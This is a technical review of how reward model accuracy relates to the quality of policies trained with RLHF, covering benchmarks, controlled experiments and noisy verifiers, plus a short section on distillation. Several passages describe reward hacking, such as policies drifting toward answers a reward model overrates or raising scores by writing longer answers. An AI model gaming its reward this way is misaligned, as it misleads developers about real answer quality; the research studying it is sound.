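# Reward model accuracy and teaching value in RLHF, and the parallel finding in distillation

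## What does a reward model teach, and what does its accuracy measure?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their answers. It suits qualities, such as helpfulness, that people recognize more easily than they define. People compare answers to the same prompt, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer to any prompt. The language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher. People are mostly not involved at this stage, so what the language model learns about quality depends on the reward model's scores.

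Developers mostly judge reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that a model ranks in the right order. This makes sense if a more accurate reward model trains a better language model. In distillation, one language model (the teacher) supplies training material, such as labels, for a weaker one (the student), and people similarly assume that a stronger teacher supplies better material. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) points to counterexamples to both assumptions. If both assumptions sometimes fail, whether they fail for the same reasons is a separate question.

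### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a pretrained language model learns to predict good example answers token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The best-known early case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts. The fine-tuned model is the initial policy. "Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the language model seen as a probability distribution, where $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$.

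Ideal answers are expensive to write, and as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose a perfect one. So the next step collects comparisons. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a chosen answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. To get from pairs to scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of a person preferring one answer depends only on the gap between the two scores:

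$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 3 about 95%. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a single number, and it trains to make the observed preferences as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing

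$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

Adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves this loss unchanged. A score of 2.5 therefore means nothing by itself.

The labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. In a separate test, the team's reward models were 72% accurate at predicting the preferences of contractors whose labels they had trained on, and 70% accurate for other contractors. On data like these, accuracy in the low seventies may be close to the best to expect.

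In the last step the policy trains against the reward model. The objective, in the form that Razin and colleagues use, is

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda \cdot \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big) \Big].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the initial policy. The inner expectation is the average score of the policy's current answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the initial policy. It is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$ over the policy's current answers, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away.

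Policy gradient methods work from samples because nobody can compute an average over all possible answers. In a typical step, the training program samples several answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and compares each score with a baseline, such as the average score of the other samples. It then adjusts the policy's parameters to make answers that scored above the baseline more likely and those below it less likely, adjusting more strongly for scores further from the baseline. The common variants, PPO (proximal policy optimization), RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), differ mainly in how they set the baseline and limit the size of a step.

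The score in the objective is a proxy reward. Developers want to raise the ground truth reward, the actual quality of the answers, but they have no direct access to it. If training goes on long enough, the policy can drift toward answers that the reward model overrates, and the proxy reward keeps rising while the ground truth reward stalls or falls. This is called over-optimization or reward hacking. One purpose of the KL penalty is to prevent this. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.

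In mathematics and coding, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so developers can use that check as the reward instead of a learned reward model. Liu and colleagues regard this as a complement to RLHF, because such checks capture little of what people mean by helpfulness, safety or tone.

### Best-of-N sampling and DPO

A reward model can also be useful without policy-gradient training. In best-of-N sampling, the policy produces N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. The policy does not change, so every query requires the extra sampling and scoring.

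Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the policy on chosen and rejected answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, but replaces the score with $\beta \log(\pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x))$, where $\beta$ has the same role as $\lambda$ above. Training uses no separate reward model and does not sample from the policy. A scoring model may still be used earlier, to build the pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), for instance, sampled four answers per prompt, scored them with a large language model as judge, and used the highest-scoring answer as chosen and the lowest as rejected.

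### Accuracy depends only on order

Razin and colleagues define the accuracy of a reward model $r$ on a prompt $x$ as

$$\mathrm{acc}(r) = \mathbb{E}_{\{y,y'\}\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{sign}(r(x,y) - r(x,y')) = \mathrm{sign}(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y'))\big]\Big],$$

where $r_G$ is the ground truth reward and $\mathcal{D}$ is some distribution over pairs of answers. In words: draw a pair, see which answer each reward puts ahead, and count how often the two agree. The sign function throws away the size of the gap.

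Take four answers to one prompt, and three reward models that score them as follows.

| Answer | Ground truth | Wide scores | Squeezed scores | Top two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.003 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.002 | −0.2 |
| D | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.009 | −0.9 |
| Pairs in the right order | | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 |

The squeezed scores are the wide ones divided by 100. Both sets rank all six pairs correctly, so both have an accuracy of 100%. But under the Bradley-Terry model, the wide scores give A an 85% chance of beating D, while the squeezed scores give it 50.4%. This difference affects the training loss but not the accuracy.

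Multiplying the scores by 100 again reverses a uniform squeeze, and careful studies do bring reward models to a common scale before comparing them, but rescaling can't correct an uneven squeeze. Scores of 0.8, 0.799, 0.798 and −0.9 also have perfect accuracy, and no rescaling can widen the gaps between the first three without moving the fourth much further away. Accuracy therefore doesn't measure how widely the scores spread over the answers that a policy is likely to give, which Razin and colleagues call reward variance.

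### Whose answers, and whose judgment?

The definition also doesn't specify where the pairs come from. On-policy answers are sampled from the current version of the model being trained. Off-policy answers come from any other source, such as other models or people. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) uses a strict definition that also counts answers from earlier versions of the same model as off-policy. During policy gradient training, the reward model scores only on-policy answers, but most published test sets consist of off-policy answers.

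The two accuracies can be far apart. Razin and colleagues trained one reward model entirely on off-policy pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. It ranked 76% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs sampled from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model it was supposed to train. Another reward model, trained entirely on that language model's own answers, ranked 66% of such pairs correctly and 63% of UltraFeedback pairs. Two answers from the same model tend to resemble each other, which makes them harder to rank and probably explains part of the first reward model's gap. An accuracy figure such as 76% is therefore incomplete without the source of the answers being ranked.

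Human labels are expensive, and a study that tracks the ground truth reward throughout many training runs needs a great many of them. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer it scored higher as preferred, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on 90% of those labels. While training a policy against a proxy, they could measure the policy's gold score at any point at almost no cost. Razin and colleagues also replace human labelers with a reward model, the publicly available ArmoRM.

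Such experiments measure agreement with ArmoRM, the stand-in for human judges. ArmoRM misses some things, and people may like a policy less than its ArmoRM score suggests. The labels are also cleaner than real ones, since the gold model is always consistent, while contractors disagree about a quarter of the time. These limitations seem acceptable for studying how accuracy relates to training results, because the gold model provides an exact ground truth, and so an exact accuracy, which no study with human labelers can have. It is less certain how large the effects would be with human judges.

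### RewardBench and RewardBench 2

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out portions of older preference datasets, where disagreement among labelers capped accuracy at roughly 60 to 70%. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, a benchmark built from pairs of answers in which one is better for a verifiable reason, such as a bug in the other answer's code. Each item has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and is correct if it scores the chosen one higher, so random scoring yields 50% accuracy.

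The core of the benchmark has 2,985 items in four sections: ordinary chat (358), hard chat (456), safety (740) and reasoning, which covers mathematics and code (1,431). Hard chat includes rejected answers that look polished but respond to a slightly different prompt. A fifth section, made up of older test sets, counts half as much as each of the others in the final score. ArmoRM was the leading open model in the 2024 paper, with a score of 89.0, which helps explain its later use as ground truth.

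*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the successor to RewardBench, contains 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality (475), precise instruction following (160), mathematics (183), safety (450), ties (102), and focus (495), which tests whether an answer stays on topic. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions from real users, which lowers the risk that they appeared in a reward model's training data. Outside the ties domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the reward model must score the correct answer highest, so chance accuracy is 25%. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

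Existing reward models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first RewardBench. Some of that drop should come from the format alone. If comparisons were independent, a model that wins 90% of them would win three in a row only 73% of the time, though they are not quite independent. The model in the table above that swaps the top two answers gets 83% of pairs right but would still fail the prompt in this format.

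The ties domain instead uses questions with several correct answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). Its score combines two conditions: every correct answer must rank above every incorrect one, and the margin between correct and incorrect answers must exceed the spread among the correct ones. This is the only part of either benchmark where distances between scores count. The answers in RewardBench 2 come from 20 models and from human writers, so they are off-policy for nearly any policy a developer might want to train.

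### Distillation

In distillation the student imitates the teacher instead of maximizing a score, usually so that a smaller and cheaper model acquires some of a larger one's ability. The student can learn from the teacher's written answers by ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which requires only the teacher's text, as in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016), a study of machine translation. Or it can learn from the teacher's token probabilities, following the "soft targets" of *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). At each position the student then minimizes $-\sum_a q(a|c)\log \pi_\theta(a|c)$, where $c$ is the text so far, $a$ runs over all possible next tokens and $q$ is the teacher's distribution. The probabilities carry more information than the text because they show which other tokens the teacher would nearly have chosen, but the developer needs access to them,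 and teacher and student normally have to divide text into the same tokens. *Order-Only On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explores an intermediate method, in which the student learns only how the teacher ranks the candidate tokens. Distillation can also be off-policy, where the student learns from answers the teacher wrote, or on-policy, where the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities are used to correct it at each token. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (Strauss, Fowl and Razin, 2026) describes on-policy distillation as a core component of current language model training.

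## Do more accurate reward models win in controlled experiments?

Most early research on reward models measured their accuracy or the proxy reward that policies reached, and rarely the quality of the trained policies. In 2024, three groups built reward models of differing quality, trained a policy with each, and compared the policies. All three found a weaker link between accuracy and policy quality than developers had assumed. In the study with the cleanest design, more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but the correlation was loose. The claim that moderate accuracy is better than high accuracy comes from the study with the weakest design, and later experiments give it little support.

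### Larger reward models and more data

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, 2024) compared four reward models, two with 13 billion parameters and two with 70 billion. At each size, one was trained on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs and the other on a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets. They then used each reward model to train the same initial policy, the 13-billion-parameter TÜLU 2, with PPO and the same prompts. They tested the resulting policies on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following. They also tested the reward models directly, on RewardBench and by best-of-16 sampling from the initial policy.

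| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | | about 51 | 46.0 | 5.0 | 56.8 |
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

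GSM8K is a set of school-level math problems. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the policy's answer to a reference answer. The best-of-16 average covers only the benchmarks with long answers, so it can't be compared with the last column.

All four reward models improved the policy by about five or six points, and the resulting policies were within 1.2 points of one another. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the policy with the lowest average. Size helped most clearly in math, where the policy trained with the 70B UltraFeedback reward model scored 58.0% on GSM8K and the one trained with the 13B version scored 53.0%. With the 70B model, instruction following was also 1.4 points higher and truthfulness 0.8 points higher, but knowledge and coding were about half a point lower. Results were similar with a second initial policy, based on Llama 3 8B,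 where replacing an 8B reward model with a 70B one raised the average from 64.9 to 65.8 and reasoning from 57.0 to 60.8. The choice of preference dataset made a much larger difference. Policies trained with DPO on 14 different datasets averaged between 51.5 and 61.0.

This may be partly because the initial policy had little left to learn in some areas. Much of the 13B mixture model's RewardBench lead over the 13B UltraFeedback model came from safety, where it scored 85.9 against 52.2, but the initial policy already scored 91.8 on the safety benchmarks. The training prompts also mattered. When PPO used GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, the best policy trained with a 70B reward model reached 62% on GSM8K, but the 13B UltraFeedback model did worse on any prompts other than the UltraFeedback ones it had learned from.

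These differences are small enough for chance to matter. A single PPO run took three days on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips, which makes repeats difficult. One setup appears twice in the paper, averaging 62.2 in the main comparison and 61.7 in an appendix. That 0.5-point gap is nearly half the spread among the four reward models. The 70B runs also used a weaker KL penalty (0.0325 instead of 0.05) because pilot runs showed that policies trained with larger reward models benefit from a weaker penalty. The five-point gain in math is probably real, since the Llama 3 runs also improved most in reasoning, but the order of the overall averages might well change if the runs were repeated.

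Even best-of-16 sampling and PPO, the two ways of using a reward model, gave conflicting results. On AlpacaEval 2, the 70B mixture model gave the worst score of the four reward models with best-of-16 sampling (19.0) and the best after PPO (31.6). On GSM8K, it gave the best score of the four with best-of-16 sampling (67.5%), but PPO training with it improved on the initial policy by only 5.5 points.

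Later comparisons of reward model size also found that larger models improved reasoning, but the results for other tasks were less consistent. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) compared 9B and 32B reward models in PPO. Training with the larger one gave consistently better results in mathematics, science questions and coding, but the smaller one had a clear advantage on AlignBench, a test of general alignment. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models from 7B to 72B under one RLHF recipe. The largest gave the best results on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, and about 3% higher accuracy than the 7B model on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition. Coding results differed by less than 1%. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, and one training run collapsed after about 350 steps. Training with the 72B model was stable without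 special precautions. RewardBench scores matched these results only roughly, perhaps because most of the reward models already scored above 90.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of accuracy, because a 70B reward model differs from a 13B one in much more than the share of pairs it ranks correctly.

### Ten reward models with flipped labels

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, came closer to varying accuracy alone. They trained ten reward models from the same base model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on the same collection of about 105,000 preference pairs. Before training each one, they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a different share of the pairs, picked at random. Any of the ten can serve as the ground truth, with the other nine as proxies, which makes 90 pairings. A proxy's accuracy is the share of RewardBench pairs that it ranks in the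 same order as the ground truth model.

The policy was also Llama 3 8B Instruct. The team optimized it toward each of the ten reward models in two ways: by best-of-N sampling with N set to 1,280, which required scoring some 35 million answers, and by PPO without a KL penalty. To compare results across reward models with different scales, they computed

$$\mathrm{NDR} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)},$$

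where $J$ is the average ground truth reward of a policy's answers, $\pi_0$ is the initial policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimized toward the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimized toward the ground truth itself with the same settings. Suppose the initial policy averages 2 points, the proxy-trained policy 5 and the policy trained on the ground truth 6. The ratio is then 3/4. A ratio of 0 means no gain, and a negative ratio means that training made the policy worse.

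Wen and colleagues call this the "normalised drop ratio" and use it to estimate "policy regret". Higher is better, despite both names, because the ratio is the share of the achievable gain that the policy obtained. When they write that accuracy is positively related to regret, they mean that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies.

Accuracy and this ratio had a Spearman rank correlation of 0.753 for best-of-N sampling and 0.610 for PPO, where 1 means the two rankings match and 0 means they are unrelated. The paper's Kendall rank correlations, 0.656 and 0.465, imply that, of two pairings, the one with the higher accuracy also had the higher ratio about 83% of the time with best-of-N and 73% with PPO. Choosing the most accurate proxy was a decent strategy but often missed the best policy. Under PPO, the average reciprocal rank of that proxy's policy was 0.517, about what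 it would be if the policy came second every time.

A looser link under PPO makes sense because best-of-N sampling only selects among answers the initial policy already gives, whereas PPO can move the policy toward answers that nobody has tested the reward model on.

Proxies of similar accuracy could also lead to quite different results, partly because of over-optimization. With one reward model as the ground truth, the true reward hardly fell no matter how strongly best-of-N sampling selected for the proxy's score. With another, the true reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some of comparable accuracy. This is more variation than a simple model of random noise in the scores would predict.

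The 90 pairings provide less evidence than their number suggests, because the PPO results come from only ten trained policies, each evaluated against nine ground truths. An appendix gives correlations for the same reward models at several strengths of the KL penalty. At a penalty of 0, the setting of the main experiment, the appendix reports a Spearman correlation of 0.484, compared with 0.610 in the main experiment. At penalties of 0.05 and 0.10, the correlations are 0.669 and 0.627. The correlation under PPO is therefore positive in every version, but its size is uncertain, roughly between 0.5 and 0.7.

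Random flips resemble the mistakes of careless labelers more than a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, which a policy can learn to exploit. Wen and colleagues also tested two other sources of variation, using only best-of-N sampling. The correlation was much higher when the reward models differed in their base model, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, than when they differed in how much of the training data they had seen. Wen and colleagues suspect that the reward models in the second group were too similar in accuracy. If so, accuracy is more useful for separating good reward models from poor ones than for ranking several good ones, which is the task developers usually face.

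Accuracy predicted results slightly better when it was measured with more answers per prompt. With two newly sampled answers per prompt, accuracy correlated at 0.635 with best-of-N results and 0.642 with PPO results. With five answers, which form ten pairs, the correlations rose to 0.656 and 0.671, though the best-of-N figure was still below the 0.753 from RewardBench's original pairs. For a fixed total number of answers, having more answers per prompt was generally better than having more prompts, but the advantage shrank as the test set grew. Ranking five answers also takes more work than ranking two. When the number of human comparisons was held fixed, the extra answers still helped predict best-of-N results but made no significant difference for PPO.

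The quality of the answers used to test a reward model's accuracy mattered more than their source. Accuracy on the policy's own answers had a correlation of 0.648 with PPO results, the highest of five sources, and 0.644 with best-of-N results, the lowest of the five. For PPO, the most informative pairs combined a very good answer with a middling one, presumably because training soon moves the policy to answers of that quality. For best-of-N sampling, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more useful.

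With five answers per prompt, a correlation based on the reward models' scores predicted PPO results about as well as one based only on the order of those scores (0.685 against 0.680). The distances between scores could still matter in other experiments, because all ten reward models here shared a base model, a training recipe and a penalty on large scores, so they may have differed little in how widely they spread their scores.

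Later work with learned reward models has also found that accuracy is only loosely linked to results after RLHF. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes variants of accuracy that count harmful ranking errors more heavily. These usually predict the results better than standard accuracy does, but the correlation can still be weak.

### Is moderate accuracy best?

In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made the much stronger claim that language models do best when their reward models are only moderately accurate. They trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, all with fewer than a billion parameters. The task was to write long answers to ambiguous factual questions from QA-FEEDBACK, a dataset with 3,853 training examples. The reward models were versions of Longformer, a model designed for long texts, and each scored answers for factuality,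 relevance or completeness. The team varied the reward models' accuracy by training them for different numbers of steps. They then used another reward model for each quality to score the policies trained with PPO.

| Quality | Training steps | Reward model accuracy | Accuracy of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 2 to 1,256 | 0.64 to 0.77 | 0.778 |
| Relevance | 2 to 2,852 | 0.49 to 0.69 | 0.696 |
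| Completeness | 30 to 5,730 | 0.44 to 0.70 | 0.709 |

Chen and colleagues define accuracy as the share of correct yes-or-no classifications, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the share of pairs ranked correctly. They report that the best policy came from a reward model of intermediate accuracy for all three qualities and all three sizes of T5. They attribute this to the most accurate reward models leading to overfitting, which makes the policy generalize less well.

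Overfitting is possible, but the design can't separate its effect from that of accuracy. A reward model trained for 2,852 steps differs from one trained for 500 in its accuracy, its confidence and the pattern of its mistakes, and any of these could affect the policy. The accuracies are also low. A relevance model with an accuracy of 0.49 does no better than chance, and the best one, at 0.69, would not count as highly accurate in most other studies. At most, the experiment shows that the last stretch of training, up to about 70 or 77% accuracy, did not help.

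A more serious problem is that the judges were wrong on 22 to 30% of test cases. Each was about as accurate as the most accurate reward model for the same quality (within a percentage point), so if a judge gives a low grade to a policy that this reward model rates highly, there is little reason to trust the judge over the reward model. The judges may well have made some of the same errors as the most accurate reward models, since the study used a single reward model architecture. Shared errors should have favored the policies trained with those models, so they don't explain the paradox.

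Chance could explain much of this result. The published settings list a single random seed, and the paper reports no repeated runs. It shows the main results as three-dimensional surfaces, with the best policies highlighted. If accuracy had no effect and ten reward models each trained one policy, the best policy would come from a reward model other than the most accurate one nine times out of ten. The same pattern appeared in three sizes of T5, which is somewhat reassuring, but if all three learned from the same reward models, one that happened to be good would have helped all of them.

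Comparing the winning reward models with the most accurate ones doesn't reveal a mechanism either. The winners' scores varied more for relevance and completeness but less for factuality.

### Later tests of the claim

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the closest later test. Its reward models, called judges here, are language models that read two stories and pick the better one. A 32-billion-parameter judge, fine-tuned on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the ground truth. It labeled pairs of human-written stories to train the smaller judges and later rated the trained policies. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, a smaller judge chose between them, and the policy took a DPO step on that choice.

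In one experiment, researchers saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at seven points in its training, as its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3%, and trained a policy with each version. The sixth version, with 79.2% accuracy, produced a better policy than the seventh, with 82.3%. As in the T5 study, accuracy varied with training length, but here the judge that produced the better policy was the second most accurate, far from the middle of the range. The training runs weren't repeated, so a reversal between two adjacent versions is weak evidence that accuracy can be too high.

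Raychev and colleagues also compared judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, yet the direct judges trained the better policy in seven of eight settings. The average gap between the policies at their best was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two comparisons in three. In five settings, the gap was larger than the uncertainty from resampling the comparisons. However, the two kinds of judge were trained differently, and the ground truth judge also answered directly, so it may have shared preferences with the direct judges. When another large language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it preferred the direct judges' policies in 42, about half. High ratings also didn't guarantee varied writing. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the policy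 trained with a direct judge began with the same line.

Larger differences in accuracy did matter in these experiments, at least for a while. Fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge's accuracy from about 60% to over 80%, and the policy trained with it reached a higher peak. But that policy later fell from 803 to 501 Elo points, below the 542 reached at the same step by the policy trained with the original judge. Comparisons of reward models can therefore depend on when training stops. For the direct judges, fine-tuning gave a lasting advantage, with a peak of 961 against 476.

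Mathematics and coding allow a more direct test, because researchers can start with a correct automatic check and add a known amount of error. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, did this for code generation and, unlike most of the studies above, repeated their runs with several random seeds. Results stayed within one percentage point of those with correct rewards when up to 20% of rewards were corrupted, and within about two points at 30%, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that results decline steadily as the share of wrong labels rises, with measurable losses already at 20 to 30%.

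*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such experiments, attributes the apparent contradiction between those two results to the kind of error. Randomly flipped labels partly cancel out over many samples, whereas wrong labels that match the model's own mistakes keep rewarding the same wrong answers. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives a rule for when a noisy checker can still teach, based on the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones scores 0.6. If the score is above zero, errors mostly slow training without changing where it ends up. At zero or below, more training stalls or makes the policy worse. For the same score, accepting wrong answers often does more damage than rejecting correct ones.

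None of these experiments found a benefit from moderate accuracy. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites the accuracy paradox as background, but in its own experiments correct rewards gave the largest improvements for both model families and in every type of task. Learned reward models are different because even perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee clear gaps between their scores. Razin and colleagues show that when these gaps are small, a less accurate reward model can raise the ground truth reward faster.

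## Do reward model benchmarks predict results after training?

Controlled experiments compare reward models that researchers trained for the purpose, but most developers choose among dozens of finished reward models they can download, each with a benchmark score. They can't afford to try every one in a full training run. Benchmark scores predict fairly well which reward model will pick good answers in best-of-N sampling, and a very low score is a reliable warning. Among decent reward models, though, benchmark scores are a poor guide to results after PPO. Proposed replacements for these benchmarks look much better, but researchers have tested them on only six or seven reward models.

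### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used human judges to compare policies trained with nine public reward models, mostly ones with high RewardBench scores. Each training run started from the same policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, most from real users. Each reward model scored all 16 answers. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen answer, and the one at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected answer, with the same draw for all nine reward models. The team then ran DPO on each reward model's pairs, so the nine policies differed only because the reward models had ranked the answers differently.

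The team tested the policies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors ask two anonymous language models a question and vote for the better answer. Over six days in September 2024, visitors cast 12,190 votes on these policies and a few unmodified Llama models. The table shows the Arena scores next to two measurements the team made separately on the reward models.

| Reward model | Accuracy on human votes (%) | Match with human ranking of 20 language models | Arena score of the policy |
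|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6 | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM | 60.6 | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (untrained policy) | | | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4 | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6 | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 0.76 | 1173 |
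| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best policy scored 1216, the worst 1172 and the untrained policy 1178. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so only the top four reward models clearly helped, and the bottom four made no measurable difference. The gap between the best and worst policies is modest, since voters would prefer the best to the worst in about 56% of direct comparisons. Still, the best policy came within 12 points of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a model almost nine times its size. A reward model's size did not predict its quality, and the policy trained with the largest one, which has 340 billion parameters, scored lowest.

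To find out which measurements would have predicted these results, the team built a benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). One part has 16,038 votes by Arena visitors on pairs of answers from 20 language models. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, each with 32 answers sampled from a single model. Plain accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.77 with the Arena results. The correlation rose to 0.80 when the team divided the votes into categories, such as coding or hard prompts, and gave most weight to each reward model's weakest categories. Frick and colleagues suggest that a policy can exploit any area where its reward model is weak.

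The benchmark also measures how well a reward model ranks the 20 language models overall, but this score had almost no correlation with the Arena results. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B put the 20 models in nearly the same order as human voters did, although it ranked only 57% of individual pairs correctly. Averaging over many answers can hide many individual mistakes. The ability to tell which language models are generally better also doesn't help a reward model choose among 16 answers from one policy.

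RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the Arena results. This doesn't mean that a high RewardBench score is harmful, because the team deliberately chose reward models that did well on RewardBench, and within such a narrow range the order may be mostly noise. Developers may also have tuned their reward models to the benchmark. Malik and colleagues later found that scores on the first RewardBench and RewardBench 2 matched less closely for outside reward models than for those they had trained themselves, which they regard as a possible sign of such tuning.

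The evidence for accuracy is also weaker than a correlation of 0.77 suggests. With only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. The team compared a dozen metrics across a dozen categories, so the best result is probably partly due to luck. The evidence also depends heavily on the two Athene models, which four of the same researchers had helped build. Overall accuracy on the human votes correlates at about 0.71 with the Arena scores in the table, but at only 0.28 without the Athene models.

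Answer length may explain some of what is left. A baseline that favors longer answers agrees with 59.8% of the human votes, a higher rate than three of the nine reward models. On the pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward did better than any other model tested, and the policy trained with it had the lowest Arena score. A reward model that favors longer answers, as the voters tend to, would do well on the accuracy test and would also train a policy that those voters like. When the team adjusted the Arena scores for style, their correlations with accuracy on human votes fell slightly, while their correlations with accuracy on checkable answers stayed the same.

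The table also shows that a reward model can be an imperfect substitute for people in experiments. Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the ground truth in theirs, but it agrees with only 61% of these votes. The votes are noisy, though, and even the best language model judges agreed with only 69% of them.

### Best-of-N results are easier to predict

Malik and colleagues made a much larger comparison with RewardBench 2, testing 113 reward models, including many of their own, using best-of-16 sampling. Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model that had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF, generated 16 answers to each question, and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. The team measured how well the selected answers did on seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. A reward model's average result on these tests had a correlation of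 0.87 with its score on RewardBench 2. With this many reward models, the correlation is unlikely to be due to chance.

Of the benchmark's sections, factuality had the highest correlation with overall results, perhaps because spotting false statements is useful in most tasks. The mathematics section predicted results in mathematics and coding well. The sections on focus and ties were less predictive, but none of the seven tests directly measures those skills.

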